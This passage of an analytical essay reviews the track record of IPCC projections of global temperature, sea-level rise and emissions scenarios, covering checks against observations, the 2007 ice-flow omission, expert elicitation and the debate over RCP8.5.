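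He calls this breakdown the most speculative part of his analysis, and estimates of emissions from cleared land are very uncertain. But his main point is sound, and it weakens the defence that modellers cannot be expected to predict human behaviour. Even a government that had known future carbon dioxide and methane emissions exactly would have expected too much warming if it had relied on the 1990 report. He also argues that the forcing error was nearer 43% than 55%, because the IPCC used 4 watts per square metre for a doubling of carbon dioxide and Hausfather and colleagues used 3.7. With that correction, the 1990 projection would have given 0.19 to 0.21°C per decade, so the temperature model still looks good.

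David Frame and Dáithí Stone tested the same report earlier, in a study published online in *Nature Climate Change* in December 2012. According to The Conversation's *20 years on climate change projections have come true*, they started from the 1.1°C of warming the IPCC projected for 1990 to 2030 and expected about half of it, 0.55°C, by 2010. *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers Validating IPCC Warming Projections* (dana1981, 2012), a post on Skeptical Science, gives the measured warming as 0.39°C, plus or minus 0.20°C. Frame and Stone then ran a simple model like the one used in 1990 with the greenhouse gases that had actually accumulated, and the result was much closer to the measurements.

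They also estimated how much the temperature could change in 21 years with no forcing, using 587 stretches of simulations from 24 models. In nine out of ten stretches, the change was less than about 0.19°C. The measured warming was twice that, so natural variation is unlikely to explain it. But the warming was also 0.16°C less than projected, and natural variation could explain that gap. So the evidence in 2012 was enough to show that the IPCC had been right to expect warming, but not whether it had projected the right amount.

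### The later reports

| Report | Projected, °C per decade | Measured, °C per decade | Skill on temperature | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.3 | 0.2 (1990–2017) | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 1995 | 0.13 | 0.19 (1995–2017) | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 2001 | 0.17 | 0.17 (2001–2017) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 2007 | 0.2 | period too short | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The rates for 1995 and 2001 come from McKitrick, and the skill scores come from Hausfather and colleagues. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the projection did no better than predicting no change in temperature. The scores for the later reports are very uncertain, with a range of 0.15 to 0.98 for the 2001 temperature score.

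The 1995 report missed in the other direction, projecting too little warming. Its middle path had 405 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2016, close to the actual 404, but its warming between 1990 and 2016 was 28% too slow (Hausfather, 2017, *How well have climate models projected global warming?*). Hausfather attributes this partly to the model's climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which the IPCC set at 2.5°C instead of the 3°C it now considers most likely. The clearest error in these reports' temperature physics therefore led to an underestimate of warming.

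Hausfather also compared the reports over 1970 to 2016. He found the 2001 projections 14% too slow, the 2007 projections 8% too fast and the 2013 projections 16% too fast. These figures overstate how well the models predict, because most of the period was already over when scientists ran them. Part of the 2013 gap arises because the models gave the temperature of the air over the sea, while the measurements are of the water, which warms more slowly. Comparing like with like reduces the gap to 9%. Rahmstorf and colleagues, whose results on sea level were much less favourable to the IPCC, found that the 2001 and 2007 temperature projections agreed well with measurements.

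A forecast of no change is easy to beat. Friedman proposed a harder benchmark, a straight line that continues the average warming from 1910 to 1990, 0.11°C per decade. Friedman found that the line did much better than the 1990 report and about as well as the next three. But Friedman measured warming by subtracting the first year's temperature from the last year's, so the result depends heavily on the weather in those two years. Against a fitted trend of about 0.2°C per decade, the line was 45% too low, an error nearly as large as that of the 1990 headline figure, which was too high. The 1995 projection was only slightly more accurate than the line, and the 2001 projection was clearly more accurate.

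### The slowdown of 1998 to 2012

In its 2013 report the IPCC put the rate of warming at 0.05°C per decade from 1998 to 2012, compared with 0.12°C per decade since 1951. Critics took the slowdown as evidence that the models were too sensitive, and some concluded that warming had stopped. When Friedman first checked the IPCC's projections in 2014, all four were too high, and actual warming was below the projected range for two of them.

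The slowdown was real, but part of it came from the choice of starting year. An exceptionally strong El Niño made 1998 very hot, and a trend that starts at a peak will look flat for years. Comparing whole decades avoids this problem. According to Carbon Brief's *What does it mean when a climate model gets it right?*, scientists from the Met Office and the University of Oxford forecast in 1999 that the decade ending in 2012 would be a quarter of a degree warmer than the decade ending in 1996. They used a model fitted to temperatures from 1946 to 1996. Oxford Martin School's *It's time we sorted out climate 'blips'* reports that Myles Allen and colleagues found the forecast accurate to within a few hundredths of a degree. The forecast was right about the same years that critics were citing as a failure, but one forecast, checked by people from the university that helped make it, proves little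 about models in general.

Natural variation explains much of the rest. The IPCC later illustrated this with 100 simulations from one model, all with the same forcing and differing only in natural variation. Between 2011 and 2021 the surface cooled in some simulations and warmed in others, but the heat stored in the ocean rose at nearly the same rate in all of them. Hausfather cites a study that attributes the remaining gap between the 2013 models and the measurements to variation in the Pacific, small volcanic eruptions and a weaker sun, none of which the modellers could have included in advance. On the website Climate Lab Book, the climate scientist Ed Hawkins adds that the real climate may be less sensitive than the average model, and that some records lacked measurements from the fast-warming Arctic.

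Measurements from the following years settled most of the argument. In Friedman's later check, only the 1990 projection still had a range wholly above the measured warming. The IPCC may have taken the slowdown too seriously. In 2013 it projected that the average temperature for 2016 to 2035 would be 0.3 to 0.7°C above that for 1986 to 2005, and rated the range "likely". It set the range lower than the models' results, partly because some models seemed to warm too fast. Hawkins found that every year from 2016 to 2021 fell in the warmer half of the range, and thought its lower end could be raised to 0.4°C.

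### The models that ran too hot

Until 2013 the IPCC based its long-term temperature projections largely on its models, using their average as the best estimate and their spread as a guide to the uncertainty. This worked reasonably well while most models had similar climate sensitivities. For the 2021 report, modelling centres supplied a new generation of models that were more detailed and generally better at reproducing the recent climate. But several were too hot, with very high sensitivities, and some simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers had recorded.

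A plain average weights every model equally, whether or not it fits the evidence. If eight models have a sensitivity of 3°C and two have 5.5°C, the average is 3.5°C, even if measurements have already made 5.5°C very unlikely. The models are also not independent, because modelling centres share ideas and code, so one mistake can affect several models.

The IPCC therefore assessed climate sensitivity from the warming measured since the 19th century, traces of ancient climates, and knowledge of processes such as how clouds respond to heat. It also used relationships, found across models, between something scientists can measure now and future warming. For instance, if the models that overstate recent warming also project the most future warming, the measured warming helps to rule them out. According to the IPCC's *Framing, Context and Methods*, the likely range for climate sensitivity narrowed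 from 1.5–4.5°C in 2013 to 2.5–4.0°C in 2021. The IPCC also reports that the new models' range was wider than its own very likely range. The IPCC chapter on future climate records that the assessed sensitivity was then used in the projections of future warming.

Combining different kinds of evidence was a better method than averaging, because they are less likely to share the same error. It also gave expert judgement a larger role. The authors had done the same in 2013 when projecting the next two decades, and they probably set that range too low. The estimate of climate sensitivity is better supported, because much of the evidence for it comes from outside the models.

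### Record warmth since 2023

The World Meteorological Organization estimates that the global temperature was about 1.45°C above the 1850 to 1900 average in 2023, about 1.55°C in 2024 and about 1.44°C in 2025, the three warmest years on record. In 2021 the IPCC projected warming of about 1.2 to 1.8°C by 2030, so these years are already near the middle of its range. But the range is for the longer-term temperature, which a single year can easily exceed by a tenth of a degree or more, and an El Niño raised the temperature in 2023 and 2024. If the three-year average of 1.48°C is close to the longer-term level, and warming continues at 0.2°C per decade, the temperature in 2030 will be about 1.6°C above the 1850 to 1900 average, in the upper half of the IPCC's range.

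The IPCC's 2013 range looks less likely to prove right. It is for the average temperature over 2016 to 2035, so nobody can check it yet. Using the IPCC's baseline of that time, the top of the range is about 1.3°C above the 1850–1900 average, or slightly more with later corrections to the records. Unless the next ten years are cooler than the last three, the 2016 to 2035 average will end up near the top of the range or above it.

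### A good record for the global average

In 2021 the IPCC had "medium confidence" that past projections of global temperature were consistent with later measurements, because the studies agreed but were few. The evidence that the projections were accurate is stronger now that the slowdown in warming has ended, and it is strongest for global averages over several decades. When greenhouse gases cause the planet to absorb more energy than it sends back to space, the planet has to warm until the two balance again. Winds and ocean currents move the heat around but do little to change the total over several decades. This is why even the simple models of the 1970s, which had no moving oceans or weather, could come close to the measured warming.

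Projections for particular regions depend much more on those winds and currents. In 1990 the IPCC projected temperatures for five regions and said it had low confidence in the projections. Thirty years later the measured warming was within the projected range in the Sahel, South Asia and southern Europe, and at or below the bottom of it in central North America and Australia. These results are fair, but the ranges were wide, as the IPCC lowered its figures by 30% and raised them by 50% to allow for uncertainty about global warming.

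Rainfall is harder to project. In 1990 the IPCC expected drier summers in southern Europe and central North America, again with low confidence. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021) still gives regional rainfall patterns as an example of where the newest models differ from observations, although they simulate most large-scale features better than earlier models. Extremes such as droughts and storms are also harder to project than averages, because they are rare and depend on local conditions. Natural variation is also larger over small areas. In the 100 simulations, it could hide or exaggerate the long-term trend in British summer temperatures for more than 20 years, so it may take several decades of measurements to judge a regional projection fairly.

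## The IPCC's projections of sea level, and what it did when experts could not agree

As the planet warms, sea level rises because seawater expands, glaciers melt, and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica can lose ice faster than snow replaces it. People also move water between land and sea by pumping groundwater and building dams. The IPCC projects each contribution separately and adds them up. Scientists can work out global temperature from a single energy balance, but they have no comparable way to calculate how fast an ice sheet can slide into the ocean, and the IPCC's record on sea level is patchier than its record on temperature.

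### Checks against tide gauges and satellites

Satellites have measured sea level since the early 1990s. For earlier years, scientists rely on tide gauges, which are unevenly spread and often stand on land that is rising or sinking.

| Report | Years compared | Projected rise | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 30 years from the mid-1990s | almost 8 cm | 9 cm |
| 2001 | 1993–2011 | 2.0 mm a year | 3.2 mm a year |
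| 2013 | 2007–2018 | 3.8–3.9 mm a year | 3.7–4.0 mm a year |
| 2019 (special report) | 2007–2018 | 3.7–3.9 mm a year | 3.7–4.0 mm a year |

The worst result in the table comes from *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012). The sea rose 60% faster than the IPCC's central 2001 projection, so the projection was about 38% too low. The 2007 projections were nearly the same over those years. The 2007 models also gave too little rise for 1961 to 2003, at 1.2 mm a year against a measured 1.8 mm, so a temporary burst of ice loss is unlikely to be the full explanation.

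Satellite error probably accounts for part of the gap between the 2001 projection and the measured rise, because researchers have since found that the first instrument drifted. *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations* (Wang, Church and colleagues, 2021) uses corrected records, which give an average rise of about 3 mm a year since 1993, with the rate increasing by very roughly 0.8 mm a year each decade. Those figures imply a rise of about 2.7 mm a year between 1993 and 2011, which would make the projection about a quarter too low.

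The 1995 report did better. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a 2025 paper by Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues, who compared the report's projections with 30 years of satellite data. Its projection of the total rise was only about a centimetre too low, but it underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm. It must therefore have overestimated the other contributions by about a centimetre, which offset about half of the error about the ice.

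A projection that attributes too much sea-level rise to glaciers and too little to ice sheets can be accurate over 30 years, because the two errors cancel, but far too low over a century. By the IPCC's 2007 figures, all the glaciers outside the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets hold only enough water to raise the sea by 15 to 37 cm, so their contribution must eventually shrink. Greenland's ice could raise it by about 7 metres and West Antarctica's by about 5.

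The 2013 projections pass a stricter test. Wang and colleagues found that they matched both the satellites and the average of 177 tide gauges. Slangen, Palmer and colleagues, in *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6*, checked the contributions one at a time. Antarctica, Greenland and the expansion of seawater were all close to the middle of the projected ranges. Glaciers were at the lower end and water from the land was at the upper end, so two smaller errors offset each other. The models had also improved a great deal. Slangen and colleagues report that models explained only 51% of the measured rise between 1901 and 1990, but 99% of the rise between 2006 and 2015.

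The studies reach different verdicts mainly because they test different reports over different years. The comparison for the 1995 report covers a longer period, which includes years when the IPCC expected the sea to be rising faster. The 2013 projections were easier to get right, because six of the years in the comparison had passed before the IPCC published them and satellites had by then measured the ice sheets' losses. Wang and colleagues warn that agreement up to 2018 is little guide to whether those losses will speed up late in the century. The projections for low and high emissions are nearly identical until the 2030s, so the measurements cannot yet show which path the sea is following.

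The local projections that coastal planners need have also held up fairly well. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, found that projections agreed with observations over 96% of the ocean's area after filtering out natural variation, though they tended to overstate the rise due to melting ice and other added water.

### Leaving the ice flow out

An ice sheet loses ice when its surface melts and when glaciers at its edges carry ice into the sea. Many of these glaciers end in floating ice shelves that catch on islands and shallow seabed and hold back the ice behind them. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B shelf in Antarctica broke up within about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. The ice-sheet models of the time could not simulate the collapse or the glaciers' loss of support.

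In 2001 the IPCC judged a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet very unlikely this century and left it out of its projected range of sea-level rise. Until then, scientists had thought Antarctica was contributing almost nothing to the rise, according to the Antarctic Environments Portal. *The rapid disintegration of projections*, by O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, traces how agreement about the ice sheet fell apart before the next report, in 2007. For that report, the IPCC had to project sea level with models it knew were wrong about the ice sheet, the part that mattered most.

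The IPCC had at least four options, according to *Climate change prediction* by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues. It could use the models' results with a warning, present several rough estimates side by side, or present its figures as a probable lower limit. Instead, it chose to calculate what it could and assume that the ice would keep flowing into the sea at the rate observed between 1993 and 2003.

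The result was a projected rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres between the end of the 20th century and the 2090s. The IPCC labelled this range "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow" and said that it had left these changes out because "a basis in published literature is lacking". For the highest emissions path, the best estimates were 28 cm from the expansion of seawater, 12 cm from glaciers, 3 cm from ice flow, which the IPCC assumed would stay constant, and minus 3 cm from the ice sheets' surfaces, where it expected extra snow in Antarctica to outweigh melting in Greenland. These add up to 40 cm, with no net contribution from the two ice sheets.

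Beneath the table, the IPCC illustrated what the ranges might leave out. It supposed that the extra ice flow, which was adding about 0.32 mm a year to sea level at the time, would grow in proportion to global warming. If warming since the late 19th century became five times as large, the flow would add 1.6 mm a year. Such growth would raise the upper ends of the ranges by 10 to 20 cm. The IPCC said that larger values were possible, but that it knew too little to give a best estimate or an upper limit.

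### How readers took the range

Many newspapers reported as good news that the IPCC had cut its highest projection of sea level rise from 88 cm in 2001 to 59 cm, or even 43 cm, in 2007. Stefan Rahmstorf, who had been in the German delegation when governments approved the 2007 summary, explained in *The IPCC sea level numbers* (2007) why this comparison was wrong. The 88 cm included an allowance for uncertainty about land ice, while the models alone had given 70 cm. The 2001 projection also ran to 2100, about five years later than the 2007 one, and covered 95% of the results instead of 90%. Adjusting for both differences lowers the 70 cm to 62 cm, practically the same as 59 cm. The summary said only in a footnote that the two reports would have had similar ranges if they had treated uncertainty in the same way.

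The 59 cm figure also fell short of a worst case because it assumed at most 5.2°C of warming. The same table gave warming of up to 6.4°C for the highest emissions path, which included the extra carbon dioxide that warming soils and oceans would release. Rahmstorf estimated that including this carbon dioxide in the sea-level figures would add about 15 cm.

In Paris, the German delegation had proposed removing the assumed constant ice flow from the table and discussing all changes in ice flow in the text. The numbers would have been slightly lower, but readers could have seen that the table left out ice flow completely. The proposal found no support. One reason the authors gave was that they could not quickly recalculate the range.

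Officials and reporters kept quoting the range as if it were complete. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer complained about this in IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process*. He gave the example of the writer Bjørn Lomborg, who was using the range to argue that sea-level rise was not a major problem. The IPCC's volume on impacts, published the same year, treated the loss of the two ice sheets as a key vulnerability, but that discussion was hundreds of pages away from the table.

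Governments with their own experts could do better. The Netherlands lies largely below or near sea level, and its meteorological institute had included uncertainty about the ice sheets in its national scenarios. The institute's ranges stayed as wide as before while the IPCC's narrowed, according to *A history of futures*, a review of Dutch water planning. Poorer countries with long coastlines mostly depended on the IPCC.

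### Does consensus favour the cautious answer?

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the sea-level range showed a general fault in panels that need agreement. In their view, such panels concentrate on the expected outcome because that is what their members can agree on, and policymakers then remember the numbers and forget the caveats. They compared the missing ice processes with the reactions on cloud particles that chemists had left out of their ozone models before 1985. They also pointed out that other methods were available, such as asking experts for their estimates or extending the past relation between warming and sea level.

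The second method simply assumes that the sea rises at a rate proportional to the warming. If it rises about 3 mm a year after 0.8°C of warming, it will rise about 9 mm a year after 2.4°C. Rahmstorf, who helped develop the method, used it to project a higher rise than the IPCC did. But past records can't show whether the relation will hold once the glaciers have shrunk and the ice sheets are the main source of the rise.

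Brysse and colleagues proposed a deeper cause than the need for agreement. They think scientists lean towards the less alarming answer, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and demand more evidence for a startling claim than for a dull one. They are also criticised more for false alarms than for understating a danger. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The weather turned warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

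Some insiders agree. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that climate scientists often expected worse outcomes than they published. Hansen (2007) recalled that when the glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that West Antarctica might disintegrate, scientists who called the warning alarmist gained more authority and seemed to do better at winning research money. These are personal impressions, though, and people who think colleagues have understated a danger are likely to remember such cases.

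Several scientists who wrote the 2007 report defended their decision, telling Brysse and colleagues that it was the best possible with the evidence they had. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) records a January 2008 letter to *Science* that accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of "several misleading statements". The editorial *Clarity on uncertainty* argued that the IPCC cannot include poorly understood processes in its calculations, and that its credibility depends on reporting what so many scientists can agree on. The research that produced higher numbers was just emerging and had missed the deadline. The IPCC's error about the Himalayan glaciers, in the same round of reports, shows the risk of printing an alarming number without proper evidence.

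This is a good argument against printing an unsupported number for rapid ice flow. It is a weaker defence of the table, because the range included an assumption of constant flow, which was also unsupported. The IPCC could have labelled the range a probable lower limit without adding a number.

The IPCC's wider record doesn't show a consistent lean towards caution. In 1990 it projected too much warming and a sea-level rise of about 20 cm by 2030, or 5 mm a year, when the actual rate has been between 3 and 4 mm. In 2007 it overstated the trend in drought, and its 2013 sea-level projections were accurate. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the 1990 figures were too high, but the studies they rely on cover only a few quantities that people had already singled out.

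A simpler explanation for both kinds of error is that scientists leave out processes they cannot model, and the direction of the error depends on what the missing process does. The early climate models left out sulphate particles, which cool the planet, and simulated too much warming. The ozone models left out the cloud reactions, and the sea-level models left out fast-flowing ice, so both underestimated the damage. Scientists' dislike of drama may still make them slower to mention an omission when it would be alarming. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea Level Rise Projections* (2018) reports that the highest projections in individual studies generally exceed the IPCC's. This may be because consensus makes panels conservative, or because the studies quote a more extreme percentile than the IPCC does.

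Later IPCC reports suggest that the critics of the 2007 sea level projections were right. For a high-emissions scenario, the IPCC's 2007 range was 0.23 to 0.51 metres by the 2090s. In 2021 it gave a likely range of 0.55 to 0.90 metres by 2100 for a comparable scenario. The two ranges do not overlap, and the slight differences in their start and end dates roughly offset each other.

### Asking experts for odds

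In 2013 the IPCC included changes in ice flow in its main range for the first time. It put the likely contribution from faster flow in Antarctica at between minus 2 and plus 18.5 cm by 2100. To allow for faults that all the models might share, it treated the interval that held 90% of the model results as only "likely" to contain the true value, meaning a chance of about two in three. It named one process that could raise the sea substantially above the likely range for total sea level rise this century, the collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on bedrock below sea level. It had medium confidence that this would add no more than "several tenths of a metre".

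The IPCC decided not to use an existing estimate based on structured expert judgement. In this method, researchers ask specialists for probabilities under controlled conditions and combine the answers by a fixed rule. The specialists first answer test questions to which only the researchers know the answers. This tests whether the specialists are well calibrated and whether their ranges are narrow enough to be useful. The researchers then ask all of them about the ice sheets and give more weight to those who did well on the test.

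According to Slangen and colleagues, the IPCC objected that nobody had recorded the experts' reasoning, so readers could not trace the numbers back to physical evidence. That is a real weakness, but "several tenths of a metre" was also an expert judgement, and nobody had tested how well calibrated those experts were.

In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published an exercise of this kind with 22 ice-sheet specialists. For a world 5°C warmer than before industrialisation, the specialists' combined middle estimate was that the ice sheets would add 51 cm to sea level by 2100, with a one-in-twenty chance of more than 178 cm. Including glaciers and the expansion of seawater raised the one-in-twenty figure above 2 metres. The specialists had far more data than those in a similar exercise several years earlier, but they were less certain because they had learned of more ways the ice could fail.

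Specialists who are well calibrated on test questions may still judge 2100 poorly, because the test questions concern things scientists can already measure. The specialists also read the same papers, so their 22 answers provide less information than 22 independent ones would. When they took part, the most discussed paper in their field described a new and frightening way for Antarctica to lose ice.

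### Cliffs of ice

That paper, published by Robert DeConto and David Pollard in 2016, introduced many people to marine ice-cliff instability. If an ice shelf breaks up and leaves a cliff more than about 100 metres above the water, the cliff may collapse under its own weight. Much of West Antarctica rests on a bed that slopes downwards inland, so the ice behind is thicker, and each collapse could expose a taller cliff and keep the retreat going. A separate process, marine ice-sheet instability, can also cause runaway retreat on such a bed without any cliffs collapsing, because ice flows faster as it gets thicker.

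DeConto and Pollard's model, which included collapsing ice cliffs, projected that Antarctica alone could raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100 if emissions stayed very high. The IPCC left this result out of the main projections in its 2019 special report on the oceans and frozen regions because the model melted the surface of the ice too quickly, which made the timing and amount of ice loss unreliable. But the report suggested that planners who could tolerate little risk might use the numbers from structured expert judgement. The same year, Tamsin Edwards and colleagues showed that models could reproduce Antarctica's past ice losses without collapsing cliffs. In 2021, DeConto and colleagues published an improved model that projected a much smaller rise by 2100.

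### The dashed line

In 2021 the IPCC set out two kinds of sea level projection. The first covers processes in which it has at least medium confidence. Where methods disagreed, it combined their ranges by taking the lowest and highest values. If one method gives a likely range of 3 to 15 cm and another gives 10 to 27 cm, the combined range is 3 to 27 cm. The IPCC did not average the two, because that would have suggested an agreement that did not exist.

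*Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene*, a study of ancient sea levels, lists the projections. By 2100 the sea is likely to rise 0.32 to 0.61 metres above its level around 2005 with low emissions, and 0.55 to 0.90 metres with high emissions. The central estimate of Antarctica's contribution is 0.11 metres in both cases, partly because warming increases snowfall on the ice sheet as well as speeding up ice loss at its edges.

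For the second kind, the IPCC added processes in which it has low confidence, using Bamber's expert estimates and DeConto's newer model of ice cliffs. Under very high emissions, the upper end of this likely range is 1.61 metres, of which Antarctica contributes 0.56. Measured from the 19th century, when the sea was about 17 cm lower, the rise is nearly 1.8 metres. The IPCC drew this upper end as a dashed line above the coloured bands on its main sea-level chart, and said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100.

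The line is the IPCC's fullest treatment of deep uncertainty. It comes with a storyline, a physically consistent account of how the outcome could happen. In it, ice shelves break up earlier than expected, cliffs and thick ice begin to retreat in many places at once, and Greenland also loses ice faster than the models project. The IPCC calls this a low-likelihood, high-impact storyline and gives no probability for it.

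The dashed line corrects the mistake of 2007 in an important way, because someone who looks only at the chart will see that the main range is incomplete. But the line marks the 83rd percentile of a set of projections that the IPCC does not trust, so it is not a worst case. A hurried reader could also easily take it for a forecast. Planners who want something between the likely range and the dashed line have little to use. Horton and Grandey note that the same poorly understood ice processes kept the IPCC from giving a "very likely" range, and they have since worked out a way to calculate one.

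The main range has gained some support since 2021. Perrette and Mengel (2025) fitted projections to tide-gauge, satellite and land-movement records and got results close to the IPCC's. These records include no ice-sheet collapse, so they cannot be used to test the dashed line.

The case for collapsing ice cliffs, one of the two supports for the dashed line, has weakened. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues used three ice models to simulate the sudden loss of the ice shelf at Thwaites Glacier, one of the fastest-changing in West Antarctica. The glacier sped up and thinned, which kept the cliff too low for a runaway collapse this century. They tested only one glacier, and it still lost ice in their models by other means. The other support is the judgement of Bamber's 22 specialists, who gave their answers before anyone had run that test.

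## Emissions and energy scenarios: the weakest part of the climate record

Every projection of temperature or sea level starts from an assumption about how much greenhouse gas people will release. Wrong emissions assumptions explain only part of the IPCC's 1990 overestimate of future warming, but these errors matter more the further ahead a projection runs, because emissions paths that begin close together can be far apart by 2100. Researchers describe these paths in scenarios, which have a worse record than the climate models that use them.

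### How researchers build a scenario

A modelling team begins with a storyline, a short account of how the world might develop, including whether countries cooperate and which fuels they rely on. The team turns the storyline into figures for population, income and technology and enters them into an integrated assessment model, which simulates the economy, the energy system and land use to calculate emissions. Climate models then use the emissions to estimate warming. Large climate models need so much computing time that modelling centres can run only a few scenarios, so researchers pick one "marker" run to represent each kind of future.

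A formula known as the Kaya identity breaks emissions into four factors:

CO2 emissions = population × income per person × energy per dollar of income × CO2 per unit of energy

Emissions grow at roughly the sum of the four growth rates, and small differences compound. Suppose population grows by 0.8% a year and income per person by 2%, while energy per dollar falls by 1.3% and CO2 per unit of energy by 0.3%. Emissions then grow by about 1.2% a year and reach 2.6 times their starting level after 80 years. If income per person grows by 1.5% instead, emissions reach only about 1.75 times their starting level.

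Six modelling teams turned four storylines into the 40 emissions scenarios that the IPCC published in 2000. The scenarios assumed no new climate policies, and the set left out what the IPCC called "surprise" or "disaster" scenarios. The IPCC ran that exercise itself but left the next sets to the wider research community. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) argues that this distance deflects criticism.

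The next set consisted of four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs, which researchers chose from existing studies because each led to a particular radiative forcing in 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, reaches 8.5 watts per square metre. In *RCP 8.5*, Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) describe a world with a large population, slow income growth and modest technical progress. Its successor, SSP5-8.5, reaches the same forcing through rapid economic growth powered by fossil fuels. Readers can therefore learn from the label "8.5" how much extra energy the planet absorbs, but almost nothing about what people would have to do to cause it.

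### Why the authors give no odds

The IPCC called all 40 scenarios it published in 2000 "equally valid" and gave none a probability, reasoning that emissions depend on population, economic development and technology, whose future course is highly uncertain. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, also decline to assign probabilities in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026). Future emissions are deeply uncertain in the strict sense because, as van Vuuren and colleagues note, other researchers have calculated probabilities only by making choices that much of the field does not share.

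Emissions also depend on what governments decide after reading the scenarios, so if the IPCC gave strong climate policy a 20% chance, it would partly be predicting how its own readers would behave.

These are good reasons not to print a precise number. But a minister who sees several lines on a chart without odds will guess them, perhaps by treating the lines as equally likely or by taking the top one as the default. The designers do make rough judgements of likelihood. Van Vuuren and colleagues require every scenario to have a "non-negligible" chance of occurring and expect those at the edges to be less likely than those in the middle. A panel could print such a ranking without claiming to know the probabilities, and the International AI Safety Report could do the same for its scenarios to 2030.

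Even specialists sometimes describe scenarios as forecasts. In the *New York Times* in September 2026, the journalist David Wallace-Wells and Hausfather called the climate results of the new scenarios "forecasts". Pielke objected in *Fool Us Once* (2026) that no such forecasts exist.

### Emissions against the scenarios

In the 2000s, economic growth in China, much of it fuelled by coal, pushed the world's fossil emissions up by about 3% a year, close to the top of the range in the 2000 set. Emissions growth then slowed sharply. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates that total CO2 emissions, including those from clearing land, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year over the decade before. It projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because the Iran conflict has reduced oil use. Coal emissions are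 still rising slightly, and total emissions will set a record.

The scenarios from 2000 therefore covered a wide enough range to include what happened. But someone looking at the latest figures in 2008 could easily have concluded that the highest scenario was coming true, and would have concluded the opposite ten years later.

The later scenarios did less well. *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) compares "baseline" scenarios, which assume no climate policy, with what happened. Between 2005 and 2017, energy emissions grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines in the database for the IPCC's 2014 report and 73% of those prepared for the 2021 report. These percentages are not probabilities, because modelling teams do not draw scenarios at random. Twelve years is also a short test for scenarios that run to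 2100.

Burgess and colleagues found that most of the error came from income per person, which grew more slowly than the scenarios assumed in nearly every region, rather than from the baselines' omission of climate policy. The scenarios were accurate on population and, for the world as a whole, on energy use per dollar. Excluding the crisis years of 2008 and 2009 almost eliminates the income error in rich countries but hardly changes it in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Burgess and colleagues doubt that incomes will catch up with the baselines before mid-century.

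Coal matters more after 2020. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expected coal use to grow much less than in the baselines. By 2040, emissions in its projections and those of several energy companies are below every baseline in both databases.

### A worst case treated as normal

In RCP8.5, the world's coal use grows roughly fivefold by 2100. Riahi and colleagues presented it as a scenario of "comparatively high" emissions, but many researchers came to treat it as "business as usual", meaning the future without further action. One reason is that the middle of the 2014 baselines lay closer to RCP8.5 than to any other RCP. Another, according to Burgess and colleagues, is that major reports paired it with a low-emissions path, as the IPCC did in its 2019 report on the oceans and the US government did in its 2018 climate assessment. Readers could then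 take the difference between the two paths as the benefit of cutting emissions.

That habit can greatly exaggerate the benefit of cutting emissions. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) calculates that warming by 2100 would be 4.6°C under SSP5-8.5, 2.9°C if governments keep their 2025 policies, and 1.8°C with rapid emissions cuts. The cuts therefore avoid 2.8°C of warming compared with SSP5-8.5, but 1.1°C compared with existing policies.

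In *Emissions*, a commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. They proposed RCP4.5 or RCP6, which lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, as more realistic baselines. Gavin Schmidt replied on RealClimate that he was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not think the change was very substantive. The climate scientist Michael Mann raised a political concern in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), noting that a *Wall Street Journal* article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied on an earlier piece by Hausfather.

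Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5, calculating that it matched total emissions up to 2050 better than the other RCPs if emissions from cleared land were added to the IEA's projections. Burgess and colleagues answered that it matched best only because Schwalm and colleagues assumed higher land emissions than any scenario in the newer set. Hausfather and Peters also disagreed, in a reply titled *RCP8.5 is a problematic scenario for near-term emissions* (2020).

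A better defence is that an extreme path can be useful even if it is unlikely. Climate scientists can use one to learn how ice sheets or harvests respond to great heat, just as a bank regulator tests whether a bank would survive a crash that nobody expects. High emissions also make the climate's response easier to distinguish from natural variation. And the planet could become very hot with lower emissions, if it is more sensitive to them than scientists think or if soils and oceans absorb less carbon. These are reasons to study a world 4.5°C warmer, but they don't justify calling that world the result of doing nothing or using it to calculate what a climate policy is worth.

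By 2021 the IPCC agreed that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 were unlikely. *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024) locates the statement on pages 238 and 239 of the IPCC's physical-science volume, where few of the officials using the scenario would have seen it.

### Lowering the ceiling

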